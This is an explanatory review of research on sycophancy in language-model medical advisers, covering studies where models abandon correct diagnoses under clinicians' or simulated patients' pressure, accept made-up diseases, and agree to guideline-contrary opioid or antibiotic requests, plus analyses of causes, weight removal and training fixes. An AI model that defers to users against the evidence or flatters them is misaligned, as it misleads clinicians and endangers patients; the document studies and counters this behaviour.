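Lopez and colleagues tried three warnings on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's notes, another told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, and the third did both. Without a warning, misleading notes had cut the share of GPT-5's lists that contained the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the other two models had lost about three points each. All three warnings removed the loss in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with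 misleading notes and a statement of doubt (73.0%) than it had alone (70.5%). Expert notes still helped all three models when warnings were added.

The warnings did less to protect a model's top-ranked diagnosis from misleading notes. They helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash little or no protection. The warnings nearly stopped models from consistently repeating steps that could do mild or moderate harm, but did not do the same for the most dangerous steps. The published percentages imply that 27 steps were potentially fatal. GPT-5 repeated 11 of these at least once without a warning, and between 10 and 14 when it was given one.

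Lopez and colleagues added the same statement of doubt to expert and misleading notes, so it didn't indicate which notes to trust. It probably worked by making the models rely more on their own analysis. A hospital might get the same effect by adding it to every message. A doctor's own admission of doubt should be more informative, because doctors who say they are unsure are probably wrong more often. The researchers tested the added statement only on notes that the models read before answering, so it may work differently when a clinician disputes an answer a model has already given.

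Telling a model not to defer to the user has had mixed results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches and also let them answer "uncertain". When the user stated a wrong belief, an instruction to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points but did not help DeepSeek or Doubao. In some settings the instruction changed right answers to "uncertain", which a test that counted only agreement with the user would have scored as an improvement.

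Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a right answer to "uncertain", but more likely to adopt the user's wrong belief when they had been uncertain at first. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the wrong belief in 56% of these cases.

### Right and wrong arguments

Lopez and colleagues also tested the model with both correct and mistaken challenges. They took conversations in which the model's list of diagnoses included the right one and asked it to choose the most likely. If it chose wrongly, a clinician argued for the right diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a wrong one that the journal's own experts had found hard to dismiss. Each argument cited five supporting facts from the case.

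In the paper, "corrigibility" is the correction rate and "resilience" is the retention rate. The last column uses the formula for their combined effect to show the share of disputed answers that can be right before challenges start to lower the model's accuracy.

| Model | Correction rate | Retention rate | Challenges help if the share of right answers is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 51% |
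| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 81% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 64% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to every correct argument and 97% of incorrect ones, so the clinician could infer almost nothing from its agreement about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer in response to about 27% of correct arguments and 6% of incorrect ones. A change was therefore a fairly good sign that the clinician was right, but the model kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers when given correct arguments.

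Which version of GPT-5 is better depends on how often it is right when people challenge it. If half of its disputed answers are right, challenges raise its accuracy by 20 percentage points without reasoning and 10 with it. If 70% are right, they lower its accuracy by 6 points without reasoning and raise it by 3 or 4 with it. The two versions do equally well at about 60%. (This assumes that real challenges are as persuasive as those in the test.)

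The two Qwen3 versions show that a model can keep its answers more often without getting better at judging when to change them. Reasoning raised the retention rate from 25% to 93%, but the correction rate fell so far that the model could barely benefit from a clinician who was right.

These rates leave out changes in confidence that don't change the diagnosis. They also come from different cases, since a model can only correct a diagnosis it got wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

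In 20 of the 21 settings, models accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the case data contradicted or that only an inexperienced doctor would suggest. But GPT-4o still accepted 89% of the diagnoses that the data contradicted and 79% of those that only an inexperienced doctor would suggest, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every wrong diagnosis.

When a clinician proposed a wrong diagnosis, leaving out the supporting facts had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 46% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave supporting facts and 17% when the clinician merely asserted the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 43% with the facts and 74% without them, even though a bare assertion warrants less change. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative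 judgement, though they did not test this explanation.

### Patients who dispute a diagnosis

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models, with reasoning switched off, on 1,391 cases. Another language model played a patient who described the symptoms, heard the diagnosis and then insisted for three turns on a different one, without adding any symptoms. The patient's claim was sometimes a plausible alternative and sometimes an unrelated disease or one the researchers had made up.

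On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. They switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted a made-up disease and GPT-5.6 Luna seldom did, but Gemma-3-27B did so half the time. Patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed persuaded the models most often, in 43% of conversations.

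A simulated patient who voiced doubt without naming another disease got the AI to change its leading diagnosis 65% of the time, more often than most simulated patients who did name one. The patient objected whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so the objection gave no evidence about whether it was correct.

High confidence only partly prevented models from dropping a diagnosis. Each model rated its confidence in its diagnoses from 1 to 5. After three turns of unsupported objections from the patient, MedGemma-27B, a model with medical training, had dropped 26.7% of the leading diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama-3.1-8B had dropped 93.5%. When the patient asked a neutral question instead, MedGemma-27B dropped only 1.9%, so the objections caused most of its changes.

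Some of those top-rated diagnoses were wrong, so a model may have been right to drop them. The ratings were also a poor guide to confidence, since models gave nearly every leading diagnosis a 4 or 5. Manoranjan and colleagues got similar results when they measured six open models' certainty from the probabilities the models assigned to their words. The harm is clearer on questions from a medical licensing exam, where plausible wrong beliefs lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points.

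Patients also press AI advisers for treatment. In October 2025, Peng and colleagues tested 19 models with simulated patients who asked for a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against. Agreement rates ranged from 0% to 100% of conversations, depending on the model. Seven models agreed less than 10% of the time and six more than half the time. Models agreed to 44% of requests for scans and 27% of requests for opioids, but the kind of persuasion made no clear difference. A model that agrees to a scan may still rate migraine as the most likely diagnosis, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the models changed their estimates.

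### Newer models and the weight of the source

The most extreme results come from older models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. None of these studies covers the leading models of December 2026. Peng and colleagues found that newer models were not consistently better at resisting patients, so the problem may persist in current models.

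Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are among the most recent models in this research. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that the right answer was a different option, the wrong one that another model had picked as most plausible.

The models accepted a false claim more often when its source was more credible. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy, a higher figure made them more likely to accept the same false answer. Experts and reference works influenced them far more than the user did. If the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually adopted the source's. This is roughly what an adviser should do, although the claims here were false. However, the user's unsupported claims influenced the models somewhat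 more than a neutral third party's did.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist better sources. For this comparison, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had got wrong, paired with a claim for the right answer, so that half of the suggestions were correct:

| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
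| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus 5 would look much better. But it also rejected most suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, including correct ones. It was not much better at telling the sources apart either, since both models followed the credible source about 1.3 times as often as they followed the user. These percentages average over right and wrong suggestions, so correction and retention rates cannot be calculated from them. A model that was more confident in its first answers would also change them less often, whoever challenged it, and that confidence might be justified.

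Prompts and other interventions that made models defer less to users also made them less responsive to credible sources. Across the four models, the interventions that reduced deference most also tended to reduce this responsiveness most, with a correlation of 0.87.

Claude Sonnet 5 seems easily swayed in this test, but it was the steadiest model with the simulated patients, adopting a plausible wrong belief in only 10.7% of conversations. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the suggestions were often correct and the model chose from a list of options. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, the user was a patient with no medical training and the model had to name a disease itself. A hospital therefore can't use one such score to predict how a model will respond to the hospital's doctors.

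### Why do models give way?

Many researchers think models give way to win the user's approval. Companies train models partly on human ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that agreeing with the user earns higher ratings. The software that predicts those ratings during training also gives agreement higher scores. This is good evidence that training rewards agreement, but it doesn't show what happens inside a model when a user disputes its answer.

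Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models give too much weight to whatever appears in the conversation, including the user's opinion. To test this, they told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions said that the score depended only on accuracy. A model that was trying to please the user should have deferred less when the user couldn't see the answer, but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. They checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer.

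That result is evidence against a deliberate attempt to please whoever is watching, but it does not rule out a habit. A person who has learned to agree with customers may keep doing so when no customer can hear, and training for approval could similarly have taught a model to overrate users' claims in general.

#### Separating the user from the evidence

*BASIL* measures how much of a model's change in belief is due to the user. The first step is to ask the model for three probabilities: that some outcome X will happen, that a piece of evidence E would appear if X were true, and that E would appear if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing E.

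Suppose a model reads half of a negotiation and gives a 40% chance of a deal. It also says that a certain concession would appear in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 30% of those that do not. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so after the concession the model should put the chance of a deal at 57%. If it says 65%, its error is 8 points. The researchers then add an opinion from a named stranger ("Emma believes there will be a deal") or from the user ("I believe there will be a deal"). If the model rises to 70% with Emma's opinion and 80% with the user's, its errors are 13 and 23 points. The difference between 70% and 80%, which the paper measures in log odds, is the effect of the opinion coming from the user. (The figures are invented.)

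The method doesn't need a reference standard, so it works for moral questions and others without an agreed answer. But it tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model could pass with absurd estimates. The target also stays at 57% after Emma or the user has spoken, so the method counts any adjustment for their opinion as an error. Comparing the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of Emma's avoids part of this problem, but a real user may know more about the case than a stranger, and their opinion would then deserve more weight.

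All the models tested moved further for the user than for the stranger. If a model was at 50% after the stranger's opinion, attributing that opinion to the user instead would bring it to about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and 76% in Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-4o mini, the stranger's opinion had about four times as much effect as the switch from stranger to user. That result fits Shapira and colleagues' account fairly well, since most of the movement did not depend on the user. The small Llama models fit it badly, because the stranger hardly moved them. These are all small or old models, so the balance may be different in current ones.

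#### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The researchers collected 512 examples in which each model had given way to a user who doubted its right answer or suggested a wrong one. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those responses would become if they set the weight to zero:

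estimated rise in loss = −*w* × (∂ℓ/∂*w*)

Here ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a response a lower probability, and ∂ℓ/∂*w* is how fast the loss changes as the weight *w* changes. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Among the rest, they set the 1,000 weights with the highest scores, about one in ten million, to zero.

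After the researchers removed these weights, the models gave way to users less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. They did about as well as before on reading, factual and coding tests. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when those sources would have corrected a mistake. The researchers had not used examples involving such sources to choose the weights. Removing similar weights at random did not harm general performance either, so deference depended on which weights they removed.

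When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Deference to users and learning from good sources therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, though much of each may depend on different ones. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights control flattery, such as excessive praise for a user's work, so the approval-seeking account could still be right about flattery.

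#### Uncertainty as a cause

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, point to a simpler cause: models give way more when they are unsure. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. They then had each model choose from a shorter list of options, offered it a new wrong one and asked whether it wanted to switch.

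| GPT-5.4's questions | Switched when its repeated answers all matched | Switched when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B showed a much larger difference on economics questions, at 7% and 77%. A model has good reason to switch more readily when it is unsure. If a suggestion favours another answer by 4 to 1, a model that was 60% sure of its answer should lower its confidence to 27% and switch, while one that was 95% sure should lower it only to 83% and keep its answer. Some of what other studies count as sycophancy may therefore be reasonable updating by a model that didn't know the answer.

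But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because models also switched when they had given the same answer all 50 times. On average, the seven models did so on 10% of economics questions and 29% of diagnoses. Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training. Their test doesn't establish that, because a model that overrated every new suggestion, whoever made it, would behave the same way. A model that gives the same answer 50 times may also still lack good grounds to be certain.

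The three explanations are largely compatible. Training on human ratings could make a model give too much weight to what users tell it, which would change its answer most often when its confidence was low. Guo and colleagues tested only models that had already been trained on human ratings, and they recommend running the same tests on models before and after that stage. Researchers could use that comparison to measure how much the training contributes.

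## What should an AI adviser do when a professional disagrees?

Language models often defer to people because of their status or insistence, and attempts to make the models firmer can also make them less responsive to good evidence. Research on doctors, judges, forecasters and models suggests a six-step procedure for avoiding both problems, though it supports the steps individually rather than the sequence as a whole.

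1. Form an answer from the facts of the case, and record it before reading the professional's opinion. Skin pathologists who saw a colleague's diagnosis moved towards it even when their own had been right, and a clinician's misleading notes made many language models less likely to list the right diagnosis. If the facts and the opinion arrive in one message, the software can remove the opinion and run the model on the facts first. Recording an answer doesn't stop an adviser from giving way later, but it does show whether that happened.
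2. Ask for the reason, unless the professional has already given one. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that a doctor and an AI may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or care about different outcomes. A difference in what they care about is no reason for the AI to change its estimate.
3. Sort the challenge by what it contains: nothing but doubt, a credential, a new fact, or an argument about evidence the adviser already has. One message can contain several of these. Courts sort challenges in a similar way when they refuse to hear an old argument again but will look at new evidence or a specific mistake.
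4. Move in proportion to the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move if the hospital has records of past disputes, and a rough likelihood ratio is better than none. People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up more right diagnoses when a clinician merely asserted a wrong one than when the clinician argued for it.
5. State the new confidence and what changed it. Tone is a poor guide, since a model can begin with "You're right" and keep its answer. A stated probability also lets the hospital check the adviser's calibration later.
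6. Leave the decision to the person responsible for it, without pretending to agree. The next doctor to open the file needs to know that there were two opinions.

The doctor, too, should record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis first could work backwards to one that fits it.

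### One scan, four challenges

Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart, who also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. In their case, everyone accepts that the scan shows a small clot in the lung. Suppose instead that an AI is 80% sure of the clot and the doctor disputes it in one of four ways. (The figures are invented.)

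| The doctor's message | Likelihood ratio against a clot | AI's new confidence in a clot | The AI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 1.25 | 76% | "I still think a clot is likely, at about 76%. There is a gap in the dye in a small artery at the base of the right lung. Did something make you doubt it?" |
| "I'm a consultant radiologist, and there's no clot." | 2.6 | 60% | "Your reading lowers my estimate from 80% to 60%, so I still lean towards a clot. What do you think the gap in the dye is?" |
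| "The D-dimer came back normal." | 8 | 33% | "If that result is from this patient and this illness, my estimate falls to 33%. A clot is now less likely than not, but I would not rule it out yet." |
| "That gap is just blur from breathing. Look at the arteries next to it." | 6 | 40% | "I checked, and those arteries are blurred too. My estimate falls to 40%. An ultrasound of the legs might help, and it needs no dye." |

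The first ratio assumes that doctors ask "are you sure?" about 30% of the AI's wrong answers and 24% of its right ones. If this doctor asks again without giving a reason, the AI's confidence might fall to 75%. The AI can then reply that its estimate has hardly changed and name something that would change it, such as an earlier scan.

The D-dimer is a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot. The ratio of 8 assumes a normal result in 40% of similar patients without a clot and 5% of those with one. If the doctor then notices that the result belongs to another patient, the AI should go back to 80% and explain why. Changing its estimate twice is reasonable here because each change followed the evidence.

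The AI should check whether the scan is blurred before it changes its estimate. Suppose it is 80% confident that there is a clot, and the neighbouring arteries are blurred in 60% of its false alarms and 10% of its correct ones. If it finds blur, its confidence should fall to 40%. If the arteries are sharp, its confidence should rise to 90%, because sharp arteries are more common when the clot is real. An AI that lowered its estimate whatever it found would just be giving in to the doctor. If blur is the doctor's only reason for seeing no clot, the AI should not lower its confidence again because the doctor disagrees, since that opinion rests on the same observation.

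The doctor might also reply, "There may well be a clot, but this patient has bled before, so I'm going to monitor rather than treat." That gives the AI no reason to change its 80% estimate. It could answer, "My estimate hasn't changed. Guidelines allow monitoring when the clot is small and the risk of bleeding is high. I've recorded my estimate next to your decision."

### Credentials the adviser cannot check

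In the second version, the AI does not know whether it is talking to a radiologist. Suppose three in four people who claim to be radiologists are telling the truth and are right 80% of the time, while the rest are guessing. Together they would report no clot on 72.5% of clean scans and 27.5% of scans with a clot, a ratio of 2.6. The AI's confidence that there is a clot should then fall from 80% to 60%. It would fall to 50% with a confirmed radiologist and stay at 80% with someone who was certainly guessing.

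An AI adviser should therefore give an unverified credential some weight, but less than a verified one. How much less depends on the setting. In a hospital system that requires staff to log in, nearly every such claim will be true, and the software can pass the person's role to the model. On a public chatbot, anyone can make a false claim without consequence. GPT-4o gave up almost every correct answer when a user posed as the chief of medicine, and no realistic weight for that claim would justify doing so.

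A checkable reason reduces the problem, because the blur is on the scan whether or not the person pointing it out is a consultant. Asking for a reason also helps with real consultants, who may not have looked at this scan. If the doctor answers only "I've been doing this for twenty years", the AI should stay at 60%, because its figure for radiologists' accuracy already accounts for experience.

### High stakes

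Pozzi and colleagues report that as many as 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die. That risk is a reason to look harder for a clot, but it does not make a clot more likely.

The danger affects how likely a clot must be before it is worth acting on. If *M* is the harm of missing a clot and *C* is the cost of a needless test, a test that would settle the matter is worth doing when the probability of a clot is above

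*C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

If missing a clot is nine times as bad as a needless test, an AI should recommend the test when it puts the probability of a clot above 10%. An AI whose estimate has fallen to 33% after the D-dimer result should still recommend the test, and can do so forcefully. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the AI should not recommend the test with the same 33% estimate.

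An AI might report 60% instead to be safe. The doctor, who also knows clots are dangerous, would then allow for the danger a second time. If the AI did this routinely, doctors would learn to discount its warnings, as many already do with drug alerts.

Users can also exploit an AI adviser's confusion between how dangerous a condition is and how likely it is. GPT-4o often gave up a correct answer when a user suggested a different one was safer for the patient. It could have kept the diagnosis and discussed whether a more cautious treatment made sense.

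High stakes justify more checks, such as running the case several times or asking for a specialist's reading. The adviser may then change its estimate, but only because of what those checks find.

### How long to persist

Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a crew member who raises a concern twice without getting an adequate response may take over the controls, on the assumption that the pilot is unfit to fly or has lost track of the situation. Anaesthetists have adapted the rule for junior staff, who raise a safety concern twice and then take it to someone else.

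Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, tested whether simulation could teach trainee anaesthetists to use the rule. The trainees first worked through a simulated obstetric case that gave them reasons to question senior colleagues. They then learned the rule, along with a way of speaking that combines a frank statement of concern with a real question, and worked through a second case. They challenged their superiors more often and more effectively the second time, though practice may explain some of the improvement. But when Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up, they found no clear benefit.

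Trainees find it hard to speak up because they fear the consequences. Software faces no such consequences and can repeat a warning indefinitely, so for an AI the rule is more useful as an upper limit on repetition. Neither a third identical warning to the doctor nor a third "are you sure?" to the AI adds new evidence.

The AI's first warning should give its estimate and the reason for it. If the doctor replies, "I've seen it, and I'm not treating because of the bleeding", the doctor has dealt with the concern and the AI can stop. If the doctor ignores the warning and the possible harm is serious, the AI might write: "I'm raising this once more because I still put the chance of a clot at 80% and can see no plan for it. If you have already considered it, I'll leave it there. If not, could you ask another radiologist to look?" After that it should stop, unless a new fact increases the danger.

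If the doctor ignores the second warning too, the AI should not override the doctor the way a pilot takes the controls. It can alert another clinician only if the hospital has set up a way to do that and told its doctors about it. Whether or not it alerts anyone, the AI should keep its estimate at 80% and continue to help with the rest of the case.

### Should a disagreement trigger a third opinion?

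Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that an AI cannot give a second opinion the way a colleague does. Two doctors who disagree can give each other reasons, either may persuade the other, and they share responsibility for the result. Kempt and Nagel hold that a diagnostic AI cannot respond to a doctor's reasons and cannot be responsible for anything. The doctor must then either follow its verdict without being able to confirm it or reject the verdict without being able to say what is wrong with it.

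They compare this to asking a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with you but dies before you can discuss the case. They think it would be wrong to simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because nobody could answer for it.

Their solution is the "rule of disagreement". If the AI agrees with the doctor, nothing more needs to happen. If it contradicts the doctor, a second doctor must give an opinion.

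Having a second doctor settle only the cases where the AI and the first doctor disagree can save doctors' time. If the AI and both doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, the second doctor has to look at only 32 cases in 100, and the final answer is right as often as if all three had voted on every case.

The argument's premise that AI cannot respond to reasons is weaker than it was in 2021. Language models do respond to them, though unevenly. GPT-5 with reasoning gave way to correct arguments far more often than to mistaken ones. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and it still cannot take responsibility for a patient.

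The rule's critics object mainly to how it treats agreement. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand argue that the burden of justification should be the same whether or not the AI agrees with the doctor, since both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues add that when both are wrong, the AI can make the doctor more confident, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation".

This problem is more serious when the two opinions are less independent. In the example above, the AI and the first doctor agree on a wrong answer in 4 cases out of 100. If the doctor repeats the AI's answer half the time, that rises to 12, and under the rule nobody looks at those cases again. A hospital can reasonably check disagreements first, because they contain more errors, but it should also check a sample of agreements.

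Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that the rule suits urgent treatment decisions. Finding another doctor takes time, and a patient with a lung clot may not be able to wait. The second doctor may also propose a third treatment instead of settling the dispute. Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnoses, so this is partly an objection to extending it to treatment.

In an example from Pozzi and colleagues, an AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners and the doctor prefers monitoring. After considering the advice, the doctor chooses a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues see this as a way to use the AI's advice without obeying or overruling it. But a compromise between two treatments isn't necessarily better than either, so the doctor still needs a reason to think a short course suits this patient.

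They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement between doctors and AI. That is persuasive for the choice of treatment, which can depend on the patient's fear of bleeding as much as on the scan. But an adviser's estimate should always follow the evidence. The adviser can find out whether the disagreement is about the estimate or the treatment by asking for the doctor's reason.

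### Why the clinician's judgement might prevail

Some philosophers think doctors should usually defer to a more accurate AI. Pozzi and colleagues attribute this view to Bjerring and Busch, who nevertheless worry that deferring would undermine patient-centred care. Many people in medicine take the opposite view. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 844 new medical students in Munich. 82.5% agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail when a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. In a separate question, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose.

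These students had barely begun their training, but practising doctors gave a similar answer. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch heart doctors and 20 patients in 2020 and 2021 about an algorithm for ruling out heart disease. Ten doctors and 11 patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision, though some doctors doubted this was fair when the algorithm could be wrong and they could not see how it worked.

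One of the doctors said that if a hospital ordered one action for every score above 6 and another for every score below it, the cardiologist would have no control over the decision and should no longer be responsible for the result. Official rules also protect the power to override. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output.

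Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules let people overrule a machine without specifying when they should. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park in England, in which five people were seriously hurt after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

Accountability is a good reason for the clinician to make the decision, but it doesn't make their diagnosis more likely to be right. An AI should therefore let the clinician decide, but it shouldn't change its own estimate for that reason. If anything, a clinician who must answer for the outcome has more need of an honest second estimate.

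If the AI's disagreement is recorded, a doctor who fears being sued may follow the AI against their own better judgement. Hospitals could reduce that pressure by recording the doctor's reason beside the AI's estimate. Sometimes the patient is the person responsible for the decision. Three of the patients in the Dutch interviews said that the final decision about their care was their own responsibility. A patient who understands that there is an 80% chance of a clot can still refuse blood thinners, and the AI should not change its estimate because either the patient or the doctor refuses.

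### What developers ask of their models

In their published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for roughly this combination of honest disagreement and respect for human decisions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already told models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not assume the user wants this just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

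The new version also limits how far a model may act on its own view. OpenAI warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for a person's, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model can point out consequences someone has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the clot case, an AI could remind the doctor that nobody has arranged follow-up, but it could not order blood thinners just because it expected the doctor to agree eventually.

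Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more detail on belief. Its standards of honesty, as quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, include sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true and trying to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning. These standards apply even when Claude disagrees with official bodies, so a consultant's title alone should not settle a question of fact. On decisions, the constitution is close to OpenAI's position. If a user wants a programming error fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way.

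The two companies differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as mainly principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character. A rule against changing a stance solely to please a user is easier to test than the demand for calibration, but a model could obey it and still give a consultant's unsupported opinion far too much weight. The demand for calibration covers both flattery and undue deference, but the model must work out how much weight each challenge deserves.

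Neither document is a reliable guide to what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anthropic asks its models for calibrated uncertainty, yet in Shapira and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every suggestion from a credible source, while Claude Opus 5 rejected most of them.

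## How can calibrated updating be trained and tested?

Developers can change how a model responds to challenges by training it further on example conversations. The obvious examples show a user disputing a right answer and the model keeping it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early step in this direction. The researchers studied versions of Google's PaLM that would agree with a user's incorrect sum even when they could tell it was wrong. They generated artificial examples from public language tasks to teach the models not to let a user's opinion change their answers, and sycophancy fell.

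Such training teaches a model to give a user's opinion no weight as evidence, which is about right when a stranger answers an arithmetic problem but wrong when a radiologist reads a scan.

### Training only against giving in

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about safety. After the model answered, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong, or for a wrong answer if it had been right. The original model corrected 72% of its errors but gave up 94% of its right answers. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse. When the better reply to a challenge was always the one that resisted it, the trained model kept 99% of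 its right answers but corrected 1% of its errors.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, looked for the same side effect in four small open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one. The questions covered common misconceptions, little-known people and places, true-or-false claims, and algebra. Before training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure and used the notes to correct 54% to 64% of their errors.

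Ma and colleagues trained each model in three ways: to resist pressure, to update on evidence, and to do both. The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-8B on the true-or-false claims. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Training | Right answers given up | Errors corrected by a reference note | Errors corrected when the user stated the note as their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
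| Update on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

The original model corrected about 80% of its errors when it saw a note, but only about a quarter after it was trained to resist pressure. Its accuracy before any challenge also fell by 7 points. Joint training produced most of the same resistance without these losses.

Results elsewhere were more mixed. Resistance training made models give up fewer right answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it also made them worse at updating on at least one measure. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave up right answers before training and did so more often afterwards on all four question sets. Joint training improved one measure but worsened another in 7 of the 16 combinations. Some of these losses were trivial, such as half a point for one model, but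 on algebra the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up rose by 11 points.

One reason may be that the two behaviours depend on some of the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to giving in and to updating. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons were the same for both, depending on the model. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. This fits the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which removing weights behind sycophancy also weakened learning from good sources.

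But Ma and colleagues compared each kind of message with no second message, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any reply. The researchers also had some success in separating the two behaviours by adjusting the models' internal activity while the models answered. When they first removed the part that the two adjustments had in common, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without making the model give in more often, up from 5.

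### Training on both kinds of challenge

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes a way to produce examples of both kinds automatically. Two small models answer a trivia question independently and then debate it for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, some instructed to be stubborn and others to be agreeable, so the conversation branches. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later.

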